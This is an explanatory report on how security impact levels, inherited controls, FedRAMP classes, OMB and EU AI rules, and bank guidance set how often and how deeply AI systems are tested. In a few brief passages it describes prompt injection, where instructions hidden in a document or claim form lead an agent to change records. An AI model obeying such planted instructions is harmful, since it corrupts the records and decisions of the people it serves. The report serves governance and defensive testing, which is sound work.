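# How impact level and inherited controls affect how often and how widely AI systems are tested for safety

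## What do impact level, inherited control and safety evaluation mean?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) rely on models trained by others. A government office or a bank usually rents access to a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text, and builds a product around it. The organisation that develops the model and offers it to others is the provider, and the organisation that uses a system built on the model is the deployer. Providers test their models for safety, and each deployer then has to decide how much testing of its own to add.

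That decision depends on how much harm the deployer's system could do if it failed, which many rulebooks express as an impact level. It also depends on how much protection and evidence the deployer can inherit from the provider. Much of the vocabulary comes from US federal information security, where agencies have had to rank their systems by possible harm since 2004.

### Impact levels and baselines

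The ranking comes from NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually cited as FIPS 199 (FIPS stands for Federal Information Processing Standard). NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that writes technical standards for the US government. Its scheme starts from three security objectives. A system loses confidentiality when information reaches someone with no right to see it, integrity when someone changes or destroys information without authority, and availability when people cannot get at the information or the system. For each objective, the agency asks what effect it would expect from a loss:

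- Low means a limited adverse effect. The organisation still performs its primary functions, though noticeably less well, and any damage, financial loss or harm to people is minor.
- Moderate means a serious adverse effect. The organisation performs its primary functions much less effectively, or people suffer significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury.
- High means a severe or catastrophic adverse effect. The organisation cannot perform one or more of its primary functions, or it suffers major damage or financial loss, or people die or suffer life-threatening injuries.

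NIST offers these as examples and joins them with "or", so a system can be high-impact without putting anyone's life at risk. The impact level also doesn't account for likelihood, so a system that nobody is likely to attack can still be high-impact. Agencies consider threats and vulnerabilities separately when they assess risk.

An agency rates each type of information first and then the system. In one of NIST's worked examples, a purchasing system holds sensitive contract information, rated moderate for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability, and routine administrative information, rated low on all three. The system takes the highest value for each of these objectives, so it is rated moderate, moderate and low. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, then sets the level of the whole system at the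 highest of the three values, which makes the purchasing system moderate-impact. NIST uses the highest value because the objectives depend on each other, and a compromise of one usually affects the others.

The single label doesn't show which ratings produced it. In another of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system rates high for integrity and availability, because false or missing sensor data could disrupt the electricity supply of a large military installation. A police force's investigative files rate high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. A system holding those files would also be labelled "high", for nearly opposite reasons, so anyone planning tests needs the three separate ratings as well as the label.

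Once an agency knows a system's impact level, it looks up the matching baseline, which is a ready-made set of controls. A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that a system must have. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) contains one baseline each for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. The controls come from NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), last revised in August 2025. It has twenty families of controls, including access control and supply chain risk management. The agency adds controls to the baseline where its risks call for them and may remove some, but it must record a reason for each removal and an official must approve it. FIPS 200 also requires agencies to assess their controls "periodically" but does not specify how often; other rules set the intervals.

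### Who runs a control

The catalogue also sorts controls by who is responsible for them. Suppose an agency rents space for its servers in a commercial data centre. FIPS 200 requires the agency to limit physical access to its equipment, and the centre has locked doors. The centre's operator buys the locks, maintains them and has someone check them, and they protect every tenant. For the agency, the locks are what NIST (2020) calls a common control and many practitioners call an inherited control, because they protect the agency's system but another party runs and assesses them. Under NIST's glossary entry for *control inheritance*, that party can also be another part of the same organisation.

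If the agency instead kept one server in its own locked cupboard, the lock would be a system-specific control, and the agency would be responsible for everything from buying it to inspecting it. The wording of the requirement is the same in both cases. NIST notes that nobody can tell from the text of a control whether it is common or system-specific, because that depends on the arrangement.

Door locks in a shared building are often a hybrid control, partly inherited and partly the tenant's own. The operator runs the locks and badge readers, while the agency decides which of its employees get badges and reports when one of them leaves. Each party has to make sure that its own part works and that someone assesses it. NIST warns that responsibility for hybrid controls can be unclear. If each party expects the other to cancel old badges, former employees can still get in even though the locks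 work. Control allocation, which means deciding which controls apply to a system and which party is responsible for each, is largely meant to prevent this.

The main arguments for inheriting controls are cost and consistency. Tenants share the expense of one operator's locks, and NIST says a shared control is often more standardised and more secure than many separate versions. Sharing can also create a single point of failure, since a fault in the operator's badge system exposes every tenant at once.

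Two organisations can have controls with the same name but different requirements, because many controls in the catalogue contain blanks that each organisation fills in for itself, such as how long to keep audit records. NIST warns inheriting organisations to compare the values in these blanks before they conclude that someone else's control covers their own risk.

### A control and a test result

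The locks that the agency inherits keep protecting it over time, whereas the inspection report it accepts from the operator records only that the doors held when an inspector tried them on a certain day. The report is an inherited result, meaning a test result that one party produces and another uses as evidence.

NIST's scheme did the most to establish control inheritance, but its guidance on baselines still separates inheriting a control from judging whether it is adequate. An agency that inherits a control does not have to build it again, and the party running the control must make current assessment results available. The agency's own officials then judge whether the control protects their system well enough, and they may find that it works as intended but is too weak for that system. Separate rules govern how far they may rely on the assessment results.

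Inherited controls and inherited test results are easy to confuse with AI. Suppose a provider runs a filter on its own machines that blocks requests for help with weapons. A deployer whose requests pass through the filter inherits a control. If the provider also publishes a test in which the model refused 98 of 100 such requests, the deployer can inherit that result, but the result does not block any requests.

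A model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is harder to classify. It comes with the model and applies to every request, much as a control does. But the 98 refusals show only how often the model refused under the conditions the provider chose, and conditions in the deployer's product may differ.

### Models, systems and two kinds of test

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. A system is everything the deployer uses: the model, the standing instructions it receives, the documents it can search, the software tools it can operate, any filters, and the staff who check its work. Staff count as part of the system because the "information resources" that make up a system in FIPS 199 include personnel.

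NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), a project to adapt its control catalogue to AI, likewise treats model weights as one component of a system, alongside configuration settings and training and test data. An overlay is a set of controls adapted to one kind of system. The title follows an executive order of September 29, 2026, which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order's definition covers the same technologies as before, according to MeriTalk's news report *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

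Testing a system for security also differs from testing it for safety. *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*, a NIST bulletin (Radack, 2004), explains that a security assessor determines how far the agency has implemented its controls correctly, whether they operate as intended, and whether they meet the system's security requirements. A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model or system can do harm or behaves harmfully. Evaluators might send it several hundred harmful requests and calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that obtain a harmful response.

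A system can do well in a security assessment and badly in a safety evaluation, or the reverse. For example, a chatbot might cost a pensioner money by giving the wrong deadline for a claim. A security assessor may still find every control in order, because nobody has stolen, altered or blocked anything. The two kinds of test sometimes overlap. If an attacker hides instructions in a document and the model follows them and changes a record, the system has both lost integrity and behaved harmfully.

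FIPS 199 ranks systems only by the effects of a security breach, so it doesn't count a wrong answer that the model produces on its own, however much damage it does. The rank may still reflect similar harm. An agency rating a chatbot that tells pensioners about deadlines has to consider an intruder tampering with its answers, and a tampered deadline hurts a pensioner about as much as a mistaken one. But the controls selected for that rank are aimed at intruders. Outside federal security, "impact level" often means a rank for how much harm a system's failure could do, whether or not anyone broke in.

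### How much testing

"More testing" can mean at least four things:

- Cadence is how often the evaluation happens, either by the calendar or after set events such as a new version of the model.
- Scope is what the evaluation covers: which risks, which components, and which conditions of use. A test of a benefits chatbot might cover wrong advice and leave out leaks of personal data, or cover English and leave out Spanish.
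- Depth is how hard the evaluators look at whatever is in scope. Fifty single questions make a shallower test than five thousand, or than a week of persistent attempts by a skilled attacker. People often use "scope" loosely to include depth.
- Independence is the distance between the evaluators and the people whose work they are judging. The developers can test their own system, or a separate team in the same organisation can do it, or an outside body.

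The frequency, breadth and depth of testing vary separately, but on a fixed budget, spending more on one leaves less for the others. An organisation that moves from yearly to monthly tests without spending more will probably run smaller ones. A provider's evaluation may be far deeper than anything the deployer could afford, yet leave out the deployer's own documents and tools.

### Three deployers of one model

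Suppose that three public bodies use the same hosted language model, which means that the model runs on the provider's machines and the deployers reach it over a network. Deployer A uses it to summarise internal meetings. Deployer B uses it to answer the public's questions about benefits. Deployer C has built an agent, a system that takes actions as well as producing text; it screens benefit claims and can suspend payments. Plausible ratings would be these:

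| Deployer | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Impact level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, meeting summaries | low | low | low | low |
| B, public questions | low | moderate | moderate | moderate |
| C, claims agent | moderate | high | moderate | high |

A's impact level stays low only while the meetings are routine. If staff start using it to summarise contract negotiations, its confidentiality rating rises to moderate, as it did for NIST's purchasing system, and its overall level rises too. B resembles another of NIST's examples, a web server holding public information, for which a loss of integrity or availability would have a moderate effect.

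C's impact level is debatable. Wrongly stopping one family's payment for a month causes significant harm, which would usually make C moderate. The argument for rating it high is that someone who gained control of the agent could suspend thousands of payments in a day, and a benefits agency that cannot pay benefits has lost a primary function. Not every scheme would rate C high. In a discussion draft for its overlay project, NIST (2026) assumed that AI systems, including one that screens job applicants, are moderate-impact, and said it planned to revisit the assumption.

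All three deployers inherit the locks on the provider's data centre and the filter on its service. Access to the model is a hybrid control for each of them, because the provider checks the secret key sent with every request, while the deployer keeps the key safe and decides which employees may use it. C also needs system-specific controls that A does not need, such as a limit on how many payments the agent can suspend before an official has to approve more. The provider's test results are the same for all three deployers and do not cover that limit.

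A deployment can also move between rows of the table without a change of model. America.gov, the federal portal that opened on September 29, 2026, uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer plain-language questions about government services, which puts it close to B. MeriTalk reported that the site was expected to add transactions later in the year, including passport renewal and enrolment in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. Each addition would move it closer to C.

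## How do US federal security rules turn an impact level into a testing schedule?

An agency that rates its system low, moderate or high impact gets a list of controls from NIST, but it mostly decides for itself how often to test them. Cloud services are the main exception. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, certifies the security of cloud services for federal use and sets testing intervals in days, months and years. When a public body rents a hosted language model, FedRAMP's intervals cover the rented service, and the public body decides how often to test whatever it builds around that service.

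### What the impact level fixes

The impact level determines which controls the agency has to test. Higher levels have longer baselines of controls, and each control is divided into assessment objectives, single statements that an assessor marks as satisfied or not. *NIST Risk Management Framework 800-53A Assessment Objectives* (2022), a blog post, counts 1,374 objectives for low-impact systems, 1,890 for moderate and 2,165 for high. By that count, a high-impact system has about 58% more objectives to check than a low-impact one. From moderate upwards, NIST's baselines also call for assessors who are independent of the people running the system. Only the high baseline requires penetration testing, in which testers attack the system as an intruder would.

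Two controls deal with timing, and all three baselines include both of them:

- CA-2, Control Assessments, requires the agency to have its controls assessed. The agency fills in how often.
- *CA-7 Continuous Monitoring* requires the agency to choose what it will measure, analyse the results, respond to them and report to officials. This control has three blanks for frequency: one for monitoring, one for assessing whether controls are effective and one for reporting.

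An agency cannot set a CA-2 assessment interval longer than a year, because FISMA, the federal information security law, requires an assessment every year. The law still lets agencies spread out the work. Under an older revision of the monitoring control, *CA-07 Continuous Monitoring*, agencies could count the current year's monitoring results towards the annual assessment. NIST also expected thorough monitoring to considerably reduce the effort of renewing a system's approval.

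### How hard to look, and how often

NIST's guide for assessors, SP 800-53A, covers how thorough a test is. Assessors examine documents and equipment, interview staff, and test mechanisms. The guide grades the depth and coverage of this work as basic, focused, or comprehensive. Coverage includes how many mechanisms the assessors test and how many people they interview.

If a rule says that departing employees must lose their accounts, an assessor doing a basic assessment might read the procedure and look at a few closed accounts. In a comprehensive assessment, the assessor might go through every departure in the past year and try to log in with the old passwords.

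NIST does not tie these grades to the impact level. In an announcement reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*, NIST let each organisation decide the extent, rigour and intensity of its assessments based on its own risk assessment. Two moderate-impact systems can therefore have the same list of controls and get very different tests.

Frequency works in a similar way. Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues (2011), in *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, which NIST published as SP 800-137, listed criteria for deciding how often to monitor each control. When the guide came out, NIST (2011) reported Dempsey's advice against following a generic checklist and noted that the frequency may differ for each control. A training company's summary, The Art of Service's *Monitoring Metrics, Measures, and Frequencies*, gives the criteria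 as including:

- the control's volatility, meaning how often it changes
- the system's impact level
- the organisation's tolerance for risk
- the threats it faces

Impact level is only one factor in deciding how often to test, and others can outweigh it. The list of software installed on a low-impact system may change daily, while the door locks protecting a high-impact system may stay the same for years, so there is a good case for checking the software more often. A hosted model that its provider replaces every few months is also volatile, which is a reason to test it often even where the impact level is low.

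Under NIST's rules, a "moderate" impact level doesn't determine how many tests a system gets in a year, so the only way to find out is to read the agency's monitoring strategy.

### FedRAMP's classes

FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules for 2026, launched on June 24, replace the labels Low, Moderate and High with lettered classes. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), Low became Class B, Moderate became Class C and High became Class D. Class A is a new, transitional class for companies that plan to earn a higher one later.

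FedRAMP (2026) defines a class as the category of assurance that a service supplies to federal customers, from minimal at Class A to significant at Class D. It keeps impact level as a separate term, using NIST's definition, for the harm that a breach could do. A class therefore describes how much evidence a company offers, and an agency still has to judge whether that is enough given the harm that a breach of the agency's own system could do.

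FedRAMP also runs two types of certification. Rev5, the older type, is named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue and relies mainly on documented plans. The newer type, 20x, relies mainly on measured outcomes. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027. In both types, "provider" means the company that runs the cloud service, which may not have developed the models it hosts, so "cloud company" is clearer here.

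FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires an independent assessment at least once a year for Classes B, C and D, and makes it optional for Class A. Assessors must inspect the actual safeguards, including the underlying code where appropriate, and may not review only documents or screenshots. The table lists these requirements alongside the checks that cloud companies run on themselves.

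| | Class B (was Low) | Class C (was Moderate) | Class D (was High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment | yearly | yearly | yearly |
| Rev5: controls on the yearly list | 29 | 80 | 101 |
| Rev5: every applicable control | within 3 years | within 3 years | within 3 years |
| 20x: Key Security Indicators assessed each year | all | all | all |
| 20x: company's own checks of machines and software | every 7 days | every 3 days | not yet set |
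| Rev5: company's own checks of machines and software | monthly (recommended) | monthly | monthly |
| Company's own checks of everything else | every 3 months | every 3 months | every 3 months |

In the Rev5 figures, each control enhancement, an add-on that strengthens a control, counts as a separate entry. The yearly assessment list grows with class and is about three and a half times as long for Class D as for Class B, but the interval between independent assessments stays at a year.

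Class B's yearly list includes penetration testing, but Classes C and D must use an independent penetration-testing team and also run red team exercises, which simulate a real adversary's attempts to break in. For communications protection, which covers network boundaries and encryption, FedRAMP lists no entries for Class B, 14 for Class C and 16 for Class D. A Class B company's network boundary could therefore go up to three years between independent assessments.

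One rule and one recommendation partly make up for the gaps. If an assessor finds a problem with a control, the next assessment must include that control even if it is not on the yearly list. FedRAMP also recommends, but does not require, that companies include every applicable control in every assessment. It describes the three-year rotation as the longest interval allowed, so a company that takes the full three years is doing only what is required.

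### Checks between the yearly assessments

The more frequent checks started in the 20x pilot. In *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, FedRAMP told companies in the pilot to validate machine-based resources, meaning anything that runs on computers, every seven days at Low and every three days at Moderate. Companies had to validate other resources, such as policies and staff procedures, every three months. For High, FedRAMP told companies to plan for validation more often than every three days, but it had not set an interval when the pilot ended.

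The 2026 rules kept all of these intervals. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires checks of machine-based resources every seven days for 20x Class B and every three days for 20x Class C. It requires checks of other resources every three months for each class. FedRAMP revised the ruleset on October 13 but did not change the intervals. The main change from the pilot was that persistent validation moved into the general rules. It had been one of the Key Security Indicators, the outcomes that 20x companies have to demonstrate. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) records the move as part of a revision that cut the indicators from 60 to 46.

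The frequency rises with class only in 20x, from about 52 checks a year (one every seven days) to about 122 (one every three days). A Rev5 company has to check its machines once a month at Class C or D, and at Class B the monthly check is only recommended. The type of certification therefore affects the frequency of this check more than the class does, since a Rev5 service at Class D, the highest class, has a less frequent mandatory check than a 20x service at Class B.

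Separate recommendations on scanning for vulnerabilities apply to both types and narrow that gap for companies that follow them. FedRAMP advises scanning a representative sample of similar machines every seven days at Class B, every three days at Class C and every day at Class D. For anything likely to drift from the state an assessor saw, it advises scanning every month at Class B, every 14 days at Class C and every 7 days at Class D. Every certified company must read all of these rules from December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027. In a June notice, FedRAMP (2026) explained that it had brought the rules forward to match a directive from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

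Testing under 20x also gets deeper at higher classes. FedRAMP (2026) recommends at least one automated method of checking each indicator at Class B, and requires two at Class C and four at Class D. Class C companies must keep at least six months of past results, and Class D companies at least 18 months. The yearly independent assessment covers every indicator at all three classes, although FedRAMP marks a few as optional at the lower end. As class rises, testing under 20x therefore becomes deeper and more frequent while its scope stays nearly the same, whereas under Rev5 it is mainly the scope that grows.

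Practical experience with 20x is more limited than these figures may suggest. FedRAMP announced the first full 20x Class C certification on November 2, 2026, and it published proposed requirements for a Class D pilot only in October. It wants 20x Class D to be significantly more robust than either 20x Class C or Rev5 Class D.

Changes to a service can also prompt a closer look. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that cloud companies sort significant changes into three groups. They can make routine recurring changes without telling anyone. After an adaptive change, which brings no substantial new security risk, they have 10 business days to notify FedRAMP and their agency customers. For a transformative change, which does bring such risk, they must give notice 30 business days before starting, send final plans 10 business days before, and report again after finishing the change and after validating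 it. The cloud company classifies each change itself and must explain the classification in the notice.

### NIST's overlays for AI

None of the rules described so far were written with AI in mind. NIST's overlay project could have filled that gap, but its January 2026 outline includes little guidance on how testing should vary with impact. It assumes the moderate baseline throughout, with no separate guidance for low- or high-impact systems. It also covers only predictive AI, which produces scores or forecasts, such as a job applicant's chances of success.

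Where the outline addresses frequency, it mostly ties testing to events. For vulnerability scanning, NIST proposes a scan at deployment, another after any significant change to the model or the pipeline that feeds it, and further scans at intervals based on the organisation's own risk assessment. Its advice on testing whether attackers can extract data from a model comes closest to an impact-based schedule. It suggests that the frequency of those tests may depend on how sensitive the data are and how critical the system is, but it gives no numbers.

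NIST assumes that the methods for analysing threats and vulnerabilities are consistent whether an agency develops a model itself or gets it from a vendor. A deployer relying on a vendor's analysis would have to confirm this. NIST also warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, introducing bias or reducing accuracy. It therefore widens the required analysis of changes to include model behaviour. To do this analysis properly, an agency would need something very like a safety evaluation after each change.

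NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes, an overview and a volume on predictive AI, by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended on June 30. The NIST project page, last updated on October 20, lists no draft after the January outline. NIST renamed the project that day, replacing "Securing AI Systems" with "Super Intelligence Systems" to follow September's executive order on terminology, but did not change its earlier documents. The volumes on generative AI and on agents come later in the series, which NIST hopes to finish in 2027. Until then, the three deployers from the previous section have no overlay written for their kind of system.

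### What the three deployers would get

Deployer A summarises meetings, Deployer B answers questions about benefits and Deployer C runs the claims agent. (These letters are unrelated to FedRAMP's classes.) All three rent the same hosted model, so the service has one certification class and one testing schedule, which applies to meeting summaries and payment suspensions alike. If the service holds a 20x Class C certification, the cloud company checks its machines every three days and an independent assessor visits every year. Agencies can reuse the resulting evidence. The benefits agency has to add any extra testing for the claims agent through the frequencies it writes into CA-2 and CA-7.

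The security tests would find real problems at each deployer, and miss others:

- For the meeting summaries, assessors would check that former employees cannot open old transcripts and that the agency keeps logs of who read them. They would not notice a summary that recorded a decision nobody had made.
- For the benefits chatbot, they would check whether an outsider could alter the pages it draws on or take it offline. A wrong deadline would pass, and so would answers that are accurate in English and poor in Spanish.
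- For the claims agent, they would check whether its account has more power than it needs and whether the system logs each suspension. A good red team might hide instructions in a claim form to see whether the agent obeys them. If the agent misread an honest form and stopped the payment, it would be using a power that it is supposed to have, and the security controls would all have worked.

This follows from FedRAMP's definitions. FedRAMP adopts the statutory definition of a vulnerability as a weakness that could help someone defeat the controls against an "unauthorized effort" to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The chatbot's wrong deadline involves no such effort. It would not normally be a reportable incident either, because FedRAMP limits those to incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. FedRAMP's *Key Security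 Indicators* (2026) cover staff training, network traffic, accounts, logs, backups and suppliers, among other things, but none concerns what a model says or does.

FedRAMP's testing rules could probably accommodate a safety evaluation if FedRAMP added one. They already distinguish verifying that a safeguard is in place from validating that it works. In FedRAMP's example of a firewall, the company first confirms that the blocking rules exist and then shows that traffic is being blocked. For the provider's filter for weapons requests, the second step would mean sending such requests and counting how many get through, every three days at Class C. One obstacle is that evaluators often use another model to grade the answers. FedRAMP does not accept the output of generative models as a factual record of a system's state, so these grades could not count as what it calls deterministic telemetry.

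Model updates show the gap most clearly. Suppose the provider replaces the hosted model with a version that refuses fewer harmful requests but runs on the same machines, behind the same login. Automated checks might detect that the software had changed. Whether the cloud company had to tell the deployers would depend on how it classified the update, which FedRAMP bases on the effect on security or privacy. The company could reasonably treat the update as a routine recurring change and send no notice, leaving the benefits chatbot running on a model that its agency had never tested.

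## What testing do AI rules demand of deployers at each risk tier?

Federal security rules grade a system by the damage a breach could do, while AI rules grade each use by how much the system's output could affect people. The US government and the European Union require tests for the riskiest uses, and US bank supervisors recommend them. None of the three sets a general interval for repeating the tests, though at least one private standard does.

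### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

Nearly all federal agencies have to follow OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually cited by its number, M-25-21. OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The memo has two tiers. A use of AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

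- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and similar programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including valuable property and classified information

The memo prescribes no tests for any other use. It defines "high-impact" differently from NIST, so the claims agent could be moderate-impact for security purposes and still be high-impact AI.

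OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit and detecting fraudulent claims, so the presumption covers the claims agent. An agency can overturn the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer why the use doesn't meet the definition, but the agency must then publish a summary.

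Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world. OMB does not set a number of test cases or a passing score. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and schedule for reassessment. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Only this review has to be independent, so the team that built the system can run the tests itself.

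Agencies often have no access to a vendor's code, model or data, but they still have to test. OMB says they can, for example, query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor evaluation data and get the results back.

Suppose the benefits agency has 2,000 old claims that experienced officials have decided. It can run them through its claims agent, with the power to suspend payments switched off, and compare the agent's decisions with the officials'. This tests the whole system, including the agency's own instructions and tools. If the agency had instead bought a finished screening product, it could give the vendor the 2,000 claims to run. The test result would then be inherited, but the agency would have chosen the cases.

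A vendor that has received the 2,000 claims could train its system on them, so the agency would need fresh cases for the next round. OMB encourages agencies to make sure that vendors don't train on the test data, because a system that has already seen the answers looks more accurate than it is. Both of OMB's examples use the agency's own questions or data, and neither involves reading the vendor's published results. OMB introduces the examples with "such as", though, which leaves room for other methods.

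### When federal agencies must test again

After deployment, agencies must carry out testing and "periodic" human review where feasible, and each agency chooses the interval. The agency's reassessment schedule must also cover significant modifications, which OMB defines as updates to the AI, or changes in how or where people use it, that alter its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading.

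If the provider replaces the model behind the claims agent, the old test results are misleading only if the new model treats claims differently, and the agency may not be able to tell without testing. A cautious agency would therefore rerun at least some of the claims after every model change. It also needs to hear about the change. OMB's later memo on buying language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), tells agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components to a model under contract.

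OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them, though the agency must still apply the required practices where practicable. The officer may also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, but agencies have no fixed deadline for repeating a test.

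The later memo, issued in December 2025, did not change the two tiers. It applies to every large language model an agency buys, whatever its use. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card, which is a developer's summary of details such as training, known risks and test scores. They may ask for more, including the results of the vendor's bias tests, and OMB notes that they may do so for models the public uses. All three deployers would therefore receive similar paperwork from the provider. OMB asks for it as evidence that the model is truthful and politically neutral, and the tests for high-impact uses still apply.

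### How a use leaves the top tier

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, published *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, which interprets the tiers for recruitment. OPM classifies a use of AI by what actually justified the decision. If an AI tool summarises applications and an official reads the underlying documents and reaches an independent conclusion, OPM would generally not count the use as high-impact. The use is high-impact if officials approve the AI's output without that review. OPM adds that M-25-21 prevails wherever it conflicts with OPM's document.

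Some checks also apply to AI uses outside the top tier. For résumé screening, OPM expects agencies to establish accuracy through sampling and quality assurance, with particular attention to decisions that remove an applicant. Agencies must also verify, before deployment and periodically afterwards, that AI-assisted ranking applies veterans' preference correctly. OPM does not specify a sample size or how often agencies must repeat the verification.

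Under OPM's reading, the amount of testing depends on whether officials read each file in full or rely on the AI's summary, which is hard to observe. Officials who read every file in full save little time, so they are constantly tempted to rely on the summary. A use could gradually move into the top tier without anyone changing the software. An agency worried about this could count how often its officials disagree with the AI.

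Early compliance was uneven. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that their high-impact uses met OMB's requirements, and had to stop using any that did not. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Several, including the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, did not respond and had not posted updated inventories of their AI uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies. NASA's inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review of its one high-impact use. The Department of Energy moved two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant out of the high-impact tier, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system.

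Some of these reclassifications may well be correct, since an AI office assistant rarely makes decisions about anyone's rights. But in a scheme with two tiers, moving a system to the lower tier removes all of the required tests. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* noted substantial variation in how they disclosed high-impact uses.

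### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some other systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to make clear that people are dealing with AI. Most of the rest have no testing duty.

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The first group covers AI that is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, where EU product law already requires an outside assessment. For the second group, the Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. A company may conclude that its system poses no significant risk despite a listed use, but it must document that conclusion and register the system.

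These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July 27, moved the date for listed uses to December 2, 2027 and the date for products to August 2, 2028. Systems on the market before those dates get a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly.

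The Act uses "provider" more broadly than is usual in this subject. A system's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even for its own use. The benefits agency that built the claims agent would therefore be both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. The company that trained the underlying model would be the provider of a general-purpose AI model and would have separate duties, including informing those who build on it. Below, "system provider" means the organisation responsible for the high-risk system.

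Before the system goes into use, the provider must test it against metrics and thresholds that the provider has chosen in advance to suit the system's purpose. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity.

Most system providers can do this assessment themselves. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need assessment by an outside body. Product manufacturers follow the existing product law. The European Union made clear in 2026 that adding a high-risk AI component doesn't by itself oblige a manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. If product law lets a manufacturer assess its own product by following official European standards, the manufacturer may still do so, as long as it also applies standards or common specifications covering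 all of the AI Act's requirements.

The benefits agency could thus assess its own claims agent, and the Act would not even require the separate internal reviewer that OMB requires. Certificates from outside bodies last at most four years for listed uses and five years for products.

### Monitoring and reassessment under the EU Act

After release, the system provider must monitor the system throughout its life, collecting and analysing performance data under a written plan. The Act sets no testing interval. The European Commission was going to adopt a binding template for the plans, but the 2026 law replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. The law's drafters argued that system providers need the flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. The plan is still compulsory, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

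Deployers have lighter duties, none of which requires them to run a fixed set of tests. They must follow the system provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious problems. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using most of the listed systems, and update that assessment when the facts change. Since the 2026 amendments, they may refer to relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment.

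A substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment. The Act defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. The benefits agency would change its claims agent's purpose if it started using the agent to screen asylum applications.

A new underlying model is harder to classify. If the agency hadn't planned for it, the agency would again have to run tests, this time to see whether accuracy or robustness had suffered. If the agency had instead written into its original assessment that the model would change about twice a year, and specified the tests each replacement must pass, replacing the model would arguably be a planned change. The Act would then not require a new conformity assessment, but the agency would have committed itself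 to testing after every update.

### Banks and the models they buy

US bank supervisors were asking for model testing long before either of these rules existed. In 2011 guidance on models such as those that score borrowers or estimate losses, they told banks to review each model at least once a year, to have people with no stake in the outcome validate it, and to keep checking its predictions against what happened. They also told banks that bought a model to ask the vendor for its test results and to validate their own use of the product.

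On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced that guidance and withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a risk-based approach without named tiers. Supervisors expect the guidance to be most useful for models that support a bank's significant business lines, operations and services, and most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance covers testing, monitoring and validation, including validation of vendor products. But it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, so each bank decides how often to test. In 2025, the OCC had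 clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

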